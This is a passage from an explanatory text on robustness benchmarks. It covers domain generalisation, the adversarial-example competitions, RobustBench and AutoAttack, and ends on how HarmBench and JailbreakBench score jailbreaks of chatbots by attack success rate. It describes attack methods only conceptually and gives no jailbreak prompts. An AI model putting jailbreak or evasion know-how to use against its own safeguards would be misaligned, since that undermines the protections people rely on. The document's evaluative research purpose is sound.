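Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had their own doubts about the datasets, noting that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few cartoons. They also wondered whether standard training already did as well as any method could on these tests, or whether all existing methods were equally poor.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, objected that DomainBed's larger networks start with weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so a hidden domain of photographs is hardly unseen. To find out how much this matters, they compared training the whole network on the visible domains with training only the last layer and keeping the ImageNet weights everywhere else.

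| Hidden domain | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS: art paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS: cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS: sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home: average of four domains | 67.9 | 65.5 |

For domains that look like ImageNet, learning more from the training domains did not help or did slight harm. A method could therefore climb the ranking by preserving what the network had learned in pretraining instead of by generalising from the training domains. Yu and colleagues recommend starting from networks pretrained on unlabelled images. With one such network, fine-tuning all the layers scored 57.3% on Office-Home, compared with 43.4% for training only the last layer. They read the gap as a sign of less leakage. It might also mean that the starting network was weaker, since both scores were well below those in the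 table.

Yu and colleagues also objected that DomainBed allows different settings for each hidden domain, although a real system has to handle many new conditions with one set. Separate settings make it easier to raise scores by looking at the test data. On the NICO++ dataset, choosing settings with test data raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain could have its own settings, but by only 0.72 points when three domains had to share them. The ranking of ten methods changed under the revised rules, which is not very surprising because the differences between methods were already so small. The change is a reason to distrust the order of DomainBed's ranking more than its main finding.

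A developer also can't tell from an average accuracy what went wrong. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) separated failures in a network's internal description of a picture from failures in the classifier that uses it. With the description fixed, even basic methods improved significantly. Making descriptions alike across domains, which is the aim of methods such as CORAL, was neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

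### Accuracy on the line

If special methods don't improve accuracy on shifted data, general progress in machine learning might. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. After rescaling, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts.

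The rescaling is necessary because accuracy can't go above 100%. A gain from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while a gain from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Miller and colleagues used the probit, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The probit turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. Accuracy on the line then means

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

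with the same a and b for every model. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model with 84% accuracy on familiar data would get about 69% on shifted data, and a model with 98% would get about 94%. Both lie on the same line, although one loses 15 points and the other about four.

How well a line fits is usually expressed by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. These are some of the results:

| Shift | Models | R² |
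|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a new test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same pictures in fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam to new cameras, models with ImageNet training | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam to new cameras, models without it | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the line but not off it. The line was also the baseline for effective robustness, which measures how far a model rises above it. The FMoW result is a particular problem for worst-case scoring because ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicted FMoW's official score, which is accuracy in the worst region. The official score therefore added little information about these models.

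Miller and colleagues concluded that, where the line holds, better accuracy on familiar data reliably brings better accuracy on shifted data. They left open whether improving accuracy on familiar data is the only or the best way to make models more robust. According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, other researchers went further and took the line as evidence that spurious correlations are rare in practice. A spurious correlation is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. A model that relied on such cues would do better on familiar data and worse elsewhere, so it would fall far from the line.

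The linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift has exceptions, some of them reported in the paper that named it "accuracy on the line". Among models with 95% accuracy at Camelyon17's training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data, combined with features unrelated to the answer, can reverse the slope, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse after the shift.

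### Does the misleading cue ever change?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) instead conclude from the line that the tests are unsuitable for studying misleading cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that a model may learn the background instead of the animal, because training pictures of cows usually include grass and those of camels usually include sand. If the test pictures come from another country but still show cows on grass, relying on the background doesn't lower the model's score, and the model gets credit for robustness it doesn't have.

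According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by some of the same people, a test can reveal this reliance on a cue only if, outside the training data, the cue points to the wrong answer or becomes sufficiently weak compared with the real signal.

An invented example shows what "sufficiently" means. One classifier uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time on any background. Another uses both shape and background, and is right 95% of the time when the animal is on its usual background and 40% of the time when it isn't.

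| Animals on their usual background | Shape only (%) | Shape and background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 85 | 92 |
| 90% | 85 | 90 |
| 82% | 85 | 85 |
| 50% | 85 | 68 |
| 10% | 85 | 46 |

A test in which 90% of the animals stand on their usual background contains a shift, but the classifier that relies on the background still scores higher. Below about 82%, the order reverses. A benchmark above that point will show accuracy on the line and favour models that use the background.

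Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that the line disappears when a dataset meets their conditions for exposing a misleading cue. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show the line, which suggests that these datasets can't expose such cues. But the line can also disappear for other reasons, such as the noise that Sanyal and colleagues studied, so a dataset without the line isn't necessarily a good test.

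DomainBed contains one dataset that clearly meets the condition, Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in three domains. In the first two, colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and in the third the relationship is reversed. A classifier that is trained on the first two domains and relies on colour alone gets only about 10% right in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the usual methods do well in the first two domains and badly in the third, a difference that the average over domains conceals.

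When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models with test-domain data in DomainBed, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and standard training scored 58.5%. IRM was almost two points behind on average on the other six datasets, so over all seven it averaged 69.2%, against 68.9% for standard training. When they selected models with held-out data from the training domains instead, IRM lost its advantage on Colored MNIST (51.8%, against 52.0% for standard training), probably because that rule favours models that use colour. Standard training is as good as the alternatives on DomainBed's datasets, but many of those datasets may never have posed the problem that methods such as IRM were designed to solve.

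Whether a benchmark is faulty for leaving common correlations in place depends on what it is for. If cows stand on grass on nearly every farm, a test that shows them on grass gives a fair estimate of how a model will do on the next farm, which is close to what WILDS offers. It is a poor test of whether the model can recognize a cow on a beach. In medicine, the exceptions can matter most. Stanford HAI describes a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays that had instead learned to spot chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it would miss patients who had not yet been treated.

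Stanford HAI relays the recommendation that researchers favour benchmarks without accuracy on the line and avoid averaging over datasets. Even on better datasets, the special methods might not outperform standard training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that the shifts in most of DomainBed are so subtle and involve so many features that methods may be unable to find and remove the misleading cue. More data can also improve accuracy under shift without a special method. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST with 500 training examples, standard training reached 69% accuracy on the shifted data, IRM 72%, and a network given only grey digits 82%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%.

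### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Even a dataset with a nearly perfect line may contain many inputs on which the relationship runs the other way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program called OODSelect to look for them. It works in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data, and record each one's accuracy on familiar test images.
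2. Run every model on every shifted image, and write down a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
3. Fix a number of images, S. Search for the S images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their familiar accuracy.
4. Check the correlation with models that took no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

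correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The second term penalises a selection of the wrong size, and λ sets how heavily. Both accuracies go through the probit first.

In the chest X-ray task, models had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on images from four collections and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86 when all the new images were included, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. (An appendix to the same paper gives −0.46 for a subset of this size, −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.97 for 40,000.) The table lists these results with others.

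| Shifted data | All images or comments | Correlation | Selected | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.86 | 55,000 | −0.60 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | about 1,000 | −0.77 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.33 |

Terra Incognita, like iWildCam, consists of camera-trap photographs. OODSelect selected images of bobcats half hidden or in infrared, for example, and left out images of bobcats in daylight in the middle of the frame. In PACS, the correlation for a subset of 250 sketches barely passed the threshold of −0.3 that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use for a negative correlation, and with 60% of the sketches it was about zero.

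### Does the search create what it finds?

One objection is that a program that searches for a negative correlation is bound to find one. Even if models made mistakes purely at random, the stronger models would happen to do badly on thousands of the 71,433 images, and a search would pick those images out.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations. Random mistakes would not recur in models that the search had never used. As a harder check, they ran the search on some families of network and tested the result on others. The correlation on chest X-rays became weaker, but the conclusion held. The small yield from PACS also counts against the objection, since nothing prevented the search from finding more there.

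They also drew random subsets of the same sizes. On chest X-rays, 55,000 random images gave a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set. This shows that taking a subset doesn't by itself reverse the relationship, but it doesn't address the worry about searching, because the random subsets weren't chosen by a search. The held-out models are the control for that.

Another control used the images that the most models got wrong. Their correlations were mostly near zero, so OODSelect was not simply choosing difficult images. The evidence is less clear for chest X-rays, where the 5,000 hardest images had a correlation of −0.40, compared with −0.98 for the 5,000 that OODSelect chose.

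Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusions stay the same when they compare the models' ranks, which prevents a few unusual models from dominating the result. Their figures support this for CivilComments, where the rank correlation was −0.73, and for most of the chest X-ray subsets, but not for Camelyon17's hospital 5. On 60,000 selected images from that hospital, the ordinary correlation was −0.62, but the rank correlation was +0.28. A few outlying models may have produced that reversal.

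The controls are thus good evidence that the reversals on those two datasets are real, but not that they are large. A correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how far they move. Suppose stronger models do a little worse on 5,000 images, and every model does equally well on another 50,000. The correlation over all 55,000 is still strongly negative. The affected images may therefore be only a small part of a subset.

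One public summary of the work by Salaudeen and colleagues goes too far. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 among hundreds of models shows a tendency, and does not mean that the best model on average is the worst on the new data. The abstract of the conference version is more careful and says only that accuracy on the line "can be" a product of averaging over mixed examples.

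The cause of the reversal is also uncertain, because either misleading cues or wrong labels would produce it. If an X-ray of a sick patient is labelled "no finding", a better model is more likely to recognise the illness and be marked wrong. The control with the hardest images doesn't fully exclude this, because weak models that guess will often agree with a wrong label. Researchers would have to identify a specific misleading cue to show that it caused the reversal.

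That has proved difficult. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of the images were labelled with an unusual condition of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the new images. The difference is statistically reliable, but much too small to tell a doctor which patients are at risk. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also asked language and vision models to describe what the selected pictures had in common. For Terra Incognita they got "frost", "motion blur" and "reflections or glare", but they found the method unreliable overall.

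The subsets may also be specific to the kind of model used to find them. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks, better models also did better on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the familiar and shifted images may both be new to such a model, or both may have been in its web training data.

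## What happened when attacks themselves were put on a leaderboard?

WILDS and DomainBed use the same test data for every model, but an attacker can study one particular model and look for inputs that defeat it. A defence that withstands existing attacks may therefore fail against a new one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 published defences that later papers had shown to be weaker than first reported.

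The usual way to avoid overestimating a defence's robustness is to test it with an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. By 2020 many researchers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences whose inventors had all tried to evaluate them this way.

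Many of the failures had a common cause, which researchers call gradient masking. Most attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the model still exist, about as close to the original as before. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker can get round gradient masking by designing the altered picture on a different model and then using it on the defended one.

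Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign of bad testing that they call hardness inversion, in which a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one. An attacker who can see inside a model can do everything an outsider can, so if a defence seems to hold up better against the insider, the insider's attack was probably poor.

### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference in which the inventor of a defence no longer chose the attacks. Entrants submitted 107 defences, 91 attacks meant to cause any error and 65 meant to cause a specific one. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret pictures and then ran the defences on the results. They limited the change to each pixel value to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on the 0–255 scale, choosing the limit at random for each batch of 100 pictures. The attackers wrote their programs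 without knowing which defences they would face.

With A attacks and N pictures, the score of a defence was an average over both:

Score = (1/AN) Σₐ Σₖ [1 if the defence labels picture k correctly after attack a, otherwise 0]

After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most.

| Rank | Team | Average over attacks (%) | Worst attack (%) |
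|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The defence that classified the most pictures correctly under its worst attack came only 24th in the ranking, which used total scores across attacks. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the score, so a defence that got every picture wrong under one of them would lose only 1/145 of the total, or about 0.7%. Many of the 145 attacks were also weak, especially those that aimed for a specific wrong label.

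Even the right-hand column overstates how robust the defences are, because it assumes that the attacker uses one program on every picture. An attacker who picked the best program for each picture could only do better. TSAIL's defence was a network trained to remove adversarial noise before classification. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences based on cleaning up the picture had failed against attackers who knew about them.

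The attacks were uneven too. The best one fooled the defences 78% of the time on average, but every attack had at least one defence that it fooled no more than 34% of the time. A tester who relied on one attack, even a very good one, would therefore have badly overrated some defences.

### RobustML and DEEPSEC

Competitions also end, so their tables soon lack the newest defences. The website RobustML instead kept an open list of defences, with the robustness their inventors claimed and the results of outsiders' attempts to break them. It had no standard attack of its own. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), outsiders submitted results too rarely, and the site no longer gave a full picture of the field.

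DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and colleagues, ran many attacks against many defences automatically. Nicholas Carlini published a critique of it in 2019. According to Croce and colleagues, he objected that DEEPSEC reported average performance over the attacks instead of the worst, tested defences against kinds of change they hadn't been trained for, and allowed changes that were far too large.

An average over attacks can hide a complete failure, just as an average over corruptions can. A defence that gets 95% of pictures right under each of nine attacks and none right under a tenth still averages 85.5%. Adding more weak attacks would raise that average, so a test that looks more thorough could be more misleading. The size of the allowed changes also matters, because an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to half its range can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier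 could then tell what it showed.

### How RobustBench estimates robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020. Like DEEPSEC, it uses a standard set of attacks, and like RobustML, it invites outsiders to take part. Its main leaderboard uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. The score is the model's robust accuracy within that limit.

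Nobody can compute a large network's worst-case accuracy exactly. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If each can move up to eight steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, and the picture has 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions. Some exact methods avoid trying them all, but they don't scale to large networks. The problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the network grows.

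Testers can still put bounds on a model's true robust accuracy. Attacks provide an upper bound, and certification methods provide a lower one by proving that no allowed change to a given picture can alter its label. Croce and colleagues publish only upper bounds, because certified figures are often far too low, especially for networks trained without certification.

They obtain the upper bound with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in sequence:

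1. A program follows the gradient in the direction that raises the model's ordinary loss, and adjusts its own step size as it goes.
2. A second version does the same with a different loss, which compares the model's scores for the right label and its rivals. A model can't weaken this attack just by scaling its scores up or down.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
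4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging only by the model's outputs.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. If a model labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly before any attack, and the four attacks then break 24, 5, 1 and 0 of them, its robust accuracy is 60%. A picture counts only if it survives all four attacks, so an attack that breaks none can't raise the score. This removes the main flaw of the 2017 ranking.

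AutoAttack also has no settings that need tuning. Earlier, a defence's inventors could unintentionally overrate it by running a good attack with too few steps or the wrong step size. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing toolkit, reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than before in all but one, often by more than ten points.

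### Three kinds of model the leaderboard excludes

AutoAttack works only if the gradients are informative, so Croce and colleagues decided not to accept three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs.
- Models with a random element. The same picture can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and randomness makes gradients noisy.
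- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture. Computing a gradient through all those steps is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Defences of these kinds often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Testing each one properly requires an attack designed by hand for it. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them when reliable standard tests exist. They considered reliable scores more important than making every defence eligible.

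Later work on diffusion-based purification suggests that they were right to be careful. This defence adds random noise to a picture and uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed the gradients wrongly and sampled too few random runs. Once they corrected these errors, the apparent robustness collapsed. Still, researchers have no way to enter a sound but unusual defence on the leaderboard, though they can enter a small improvement to ordinary adversarial training at once.

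AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of eligible models. Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for one defence, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Unusually, Square Attack lowered the figure by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. This looks like hardness inversion, since Square Attack has no access to the gradients but found errors that the gradient attacks missed. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times from different random points, the accuracy fell to 7.4%.

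AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable. When the leaderboard's creators wrote about this check, it flagged only Xiao and colleagues' model. Anyone may submit a better attack on a listed model, and a separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved.

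The column made little difference at the top of the table. The leading model of 2021 scored 66.58% with AutoAttack and 66.56% with one additional attack. That is reassuring, but the model's own developers supplied the additional attack, and they had less reason than a rival to look hard for weaknesses.

### What remains a worst case

RobustBench looks for the worst change to each picture but averages over the pictures, which matters a great deal if an attacker can choose the picture too. With a robust accuracy of 66.56%, an attacker who has ten randomly chosen pictures can expect at least one of them to fail with a probability of

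1 − 0.6656¹⁰ ≈ 98%

The true figure can only be higher, because attacks may have missed some of the errors.

The average also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that, among models trained against changes to every pixel value, robust accuracy varied widely across CIFAR-10's ten classes and was especially low for deer. Models with higher overall scores tended to have smaller gaps between classes, but some training methods widened the gaps without changing the overall score much.

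The budget of 8/255 is a convention that Croce and colleagues took from earlier papers, which chose it so that the altered picture would still show the same thing. A model's score at 8/255 is only an upper limit on its score at 9/255, and it doesn't measure robustness to small rotations or changes of colour. The budget for ImageNet is 4/255. RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions, which rank models by average accuracy.

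### From 66.56% to about 74%

In June 2021 the top five entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard came from two papers. The leader, a large network trained on attacked pictures and extra data, scored 66.56%. A network of the same design from the same paper scored 64.20% without the extra real pictures. The best entries were all refinements of adversarial training, which was already several years old. Croce and colleagues found that many defences with more original designs had been highly overrated when first published.

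The score then rose slowly. CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a partial copy of the leaderboard, lists two models from 2023 at 70.69% and 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). This improvement lowers an attacker's chance of fooling the model on at least one of ten pictures from 98% to 95%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how robust accuracy grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificially generated pictures. Their formulas predict that it will level off near 90%, and that going far beyond 74% by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing. They then showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the pictures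 no longer clearly showed the original object.

If that estimate is right, the assumption behind the budget fails for about a tenth of the pictures. A perfect score would then require a model to give the "correct" label to pictures that people reasonably see as something else. The gap that researchers can hope to close is about 16 points, not 26. (The human study was small, so the 90% is approximate.)

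The best models have little left to gain on ImageNet-C, while the CIFAR-10 leader of 2024 still misclassified about a quarter of attacked images. ImageNet-C uses the same fog and blur however good the models become, but an attacker searches for whatever errors remain.

### Does anyone attack this way?

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the quantity was worth measuring for security. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn picture and may change it slightly, usually too little for anyone to notice. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey these rules and couldn't find a convincing one.

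In one of their examples, someone who illegally streams a boxing match must get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because viewers will put up with it. In another, spammers build their pictures from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. In a third, an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars need to handle missing signs however good their classifiers are.

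The budget also corresponds poorly to what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can change many pixel values by a lot. Gilmer and colleagues add that the standard score is an expectation over randomly drawn pictures, "not a worst case guarantee". They also argue that a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs isn't obviously an improvement. In 2021, every model with a high score at 8/255 was noticeably less accurate on unaltered pictures than models with standard training.

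Croce and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, much as Carlini and colleagues had argued in defence of the pixel budget. This argument holds when a less restricted attacker can also make every small pixel change. It is weaker when the attacker can only hold up a printed sign in front of a camera, because the printing and the lens may distort a precise pattern of tiny changes.

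Even where the reply holds, it is a better reason to treat a low score as bad news than to compete for a high one. A model that fails at 8/255 has a known weakness, but one that improves from 66% to 74% has become more resistant to one kind of change and may not have become more resistant to others. Kurakin and colleagues had already warned that adversarial training tends to fit the changes used in training, so a model that resists small changes across the whole image may not resist large changes to the background.

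Croce and colleagues state that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They point to other benefits of robust models, such as making a network's decisions easier to understand, and they found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on new CIFAR-10 test sets. Gilmer and colleagues also accept that there are good reasons besides security to study small changes. Their complaint was about papers that claimed to make systems safer from attackers.

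### Attacks that a simple program can detect

Another objection is that AutoAttack's changes are too easy for a program to detect. They are hard for people to see, but they leave regular traces that show up when a Fourier transform breaks the picture down into coarse and fine patterns. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, trained a simple detector on these traces and used it to reject suspicious pictures. The table shows how often AutoAttack fooled a network, and how often it did so undetected.

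| Largest change | CIFAR-10: fooled (%) | Fooled, undetected (%) | ImageNet: fooled (%) | Fooled, undetected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 4/255 | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 8.7 |
| 2/255 | 93.1 | 4.9 | 100 | 28.0 |
| 1/255 | 49.6 | 11.3 | 99.9 | 43.6 |

At RobustBench's usual CIFAR-10 budget, the detector stopped every attack. In a follow-up, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) compared AutoAttack with two older methods that look for the smallest change that fools the network. On CIFAR-10, all three methods fooled the network every time. The detector caught all of AutoAttack's images but missed 53% and 43% of the older methods' images. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a test as unrealistically strong as AutoAttack could hold back the development of practical defences.

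The table also contains evidence against relying on the detector. An attacker can use a smaller change to stay hidden, and on ImageNet, attacks with a budget of 1/255 fooled the network undetected 44% of the time. The detector also rejects clean pictures. At 8/255 on ImageNet, it missed almost no attacks but had an F1 score of only 87.1%, which means it rejected more than a quarter of the clean pictures if the test contained as many clean pictures as attacked ones.

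More importantly, the attacks in these experiments targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for a picture that fools both programs at once, and Carlini and Wagner had broken many earlier detectors this way. Lorenz and colleagues list performance against new attacks as an open question. They also used networks with standard training, so the results don't show how detectable attacks on RobustBench's leading models would be.

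The objection therefore shows that the leaderboard doesn't accommodate systems that refuse to answer when a picture looks suspicious, even though refusing may be sensible. It doesn't undermine robust accuracy as a measure of what a classifier gets wrong within a budget.

### Several kinds of attack at once

A model trained to resist one kind of change may still fail under another. Dai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MultiRobustBench*, with 16 defended models and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that average performance over the attacks had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

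A model can do worse than chance because the attacker searches for a change that makes it wrong, which wouldn't work against random guessing. The result is bleak, but it depends on which attack strengths are tested, since the harshest setting of the most damaging attack can determine a worst-case score by itself. If that setting makes pictures unrecognisable, the low accuracy doesn't show a weakness in the model.

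Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness over several kinds of change. This figure is preliminary and comes from a single researcher, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence. RobustBench avoids averaging over attacks within one kind of change, and it has a separate leaderboard for each of its two measures of pixel change. The 8/255 table alone doesn't show how a model does under the other measure, or under other kinds of change such as rotation.

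### One confident mistake

Two years before RobustBench, some of the same people who had criticised narrow attack rules proposed a contest with almost no rules for the attacker. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake, whatever picture they receive. They chose a very easy task, telling birds from bicycles, so that people would agree on the right answer. The contest would work as follows:

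1. A defender submits a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", along with its full code.
2. The program must answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so it can't win by always abstaining. It must also withstand every attack that earlier contestants have submitted.
3. A review board picks promising defences and offers a small prize for breaking each one.
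4. Attackers may study the code and submit any picture at all, including photographs, computer renderings and edited images.
5. Human judges look at the picture. If they all agree that it is clearly a bird and the program answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence has lost.
6. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the total prize money.

Allowing a program to abstain makes the full worst case a less hopeless standard, since the program can decline to answer whenever a picture looks strange. A defence's result is then how long it survives, so no average over pictures or attacks can hide a failure. In the announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) say that the organisers wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so they discarded ambiguous pictures such as a bird riding a bicycle.

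Surviving 90 days would still have been weaker evidence than a proof. It would have shown only that nobody who tried had found a mistake, and the strength of that evidence would have depended on how many skilled people tried and how large the prizes were. Abstaining can also be a problem outside a contest. A photo service can leave a picture unlabelled, but a self-driving car must still do something when its classifier abstains.

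The contest was to follow a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted the pictures, and the other two searched for harmful changes to pixel values using only the model's outputs. Brown and colleagues expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would work only against these attacks, which was part of their case for the full contest.

These were some of the warm-up results, counting only the 80% of pictures on which each model was most confident:

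| Model | Date | Rotation and shift (%) | First pixel attack (%) | Second pixel attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's baseline, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The December 2019 entry came from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, whose earlier research had supplied the first of the two pixel attacks. It met the condition for starting the real contest, but that contest seems never to have begun. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still describes the organisers as checking the entry and preparing to launch. The project's listing in the software directory Good First Issue, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020.

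The page gives no reason, but cost is a plausible one. The contest needed prize money, a review board and several human judges for every submitted picture until somebody won. RobustBench needs a computer to run AutoAttack and a few people to maintain the table. Researchers who entered the unrestricted attacks contest therefore competed only in its warm-up, where the score was average accuracy against three attacks that everyone knew in advance.

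## Are language models and agents scored in the same way?

In the unrestricted contest, attackers could submit any picture, but the classifier had only two labels to choose from and the judges knew which was right. A language model can receive any text and write any text in reply, and most replies can't be checked against a known right answer. Researchers still wanted a number to compare models, and they usually again take an average over a fixed list.

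### Attack success rate

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench and Chao and colleagues published JailbreakBench, so that researchers could compare jailbreaks and defences on the same requests. JailbreakBench has a public leaderboard, as RobustBench does, and several of RobustBench's creators, including Croce and Andriushchenko, worked on it.

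The two benchmarks work in much the same way. The tester takes a fixed list of harmful requests, applies an attack method to each and sends the result to the model. A second model, the judge, decides whether the reply does what the request asked for. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which it does:

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ J(requestᵢ, replyᵢ)

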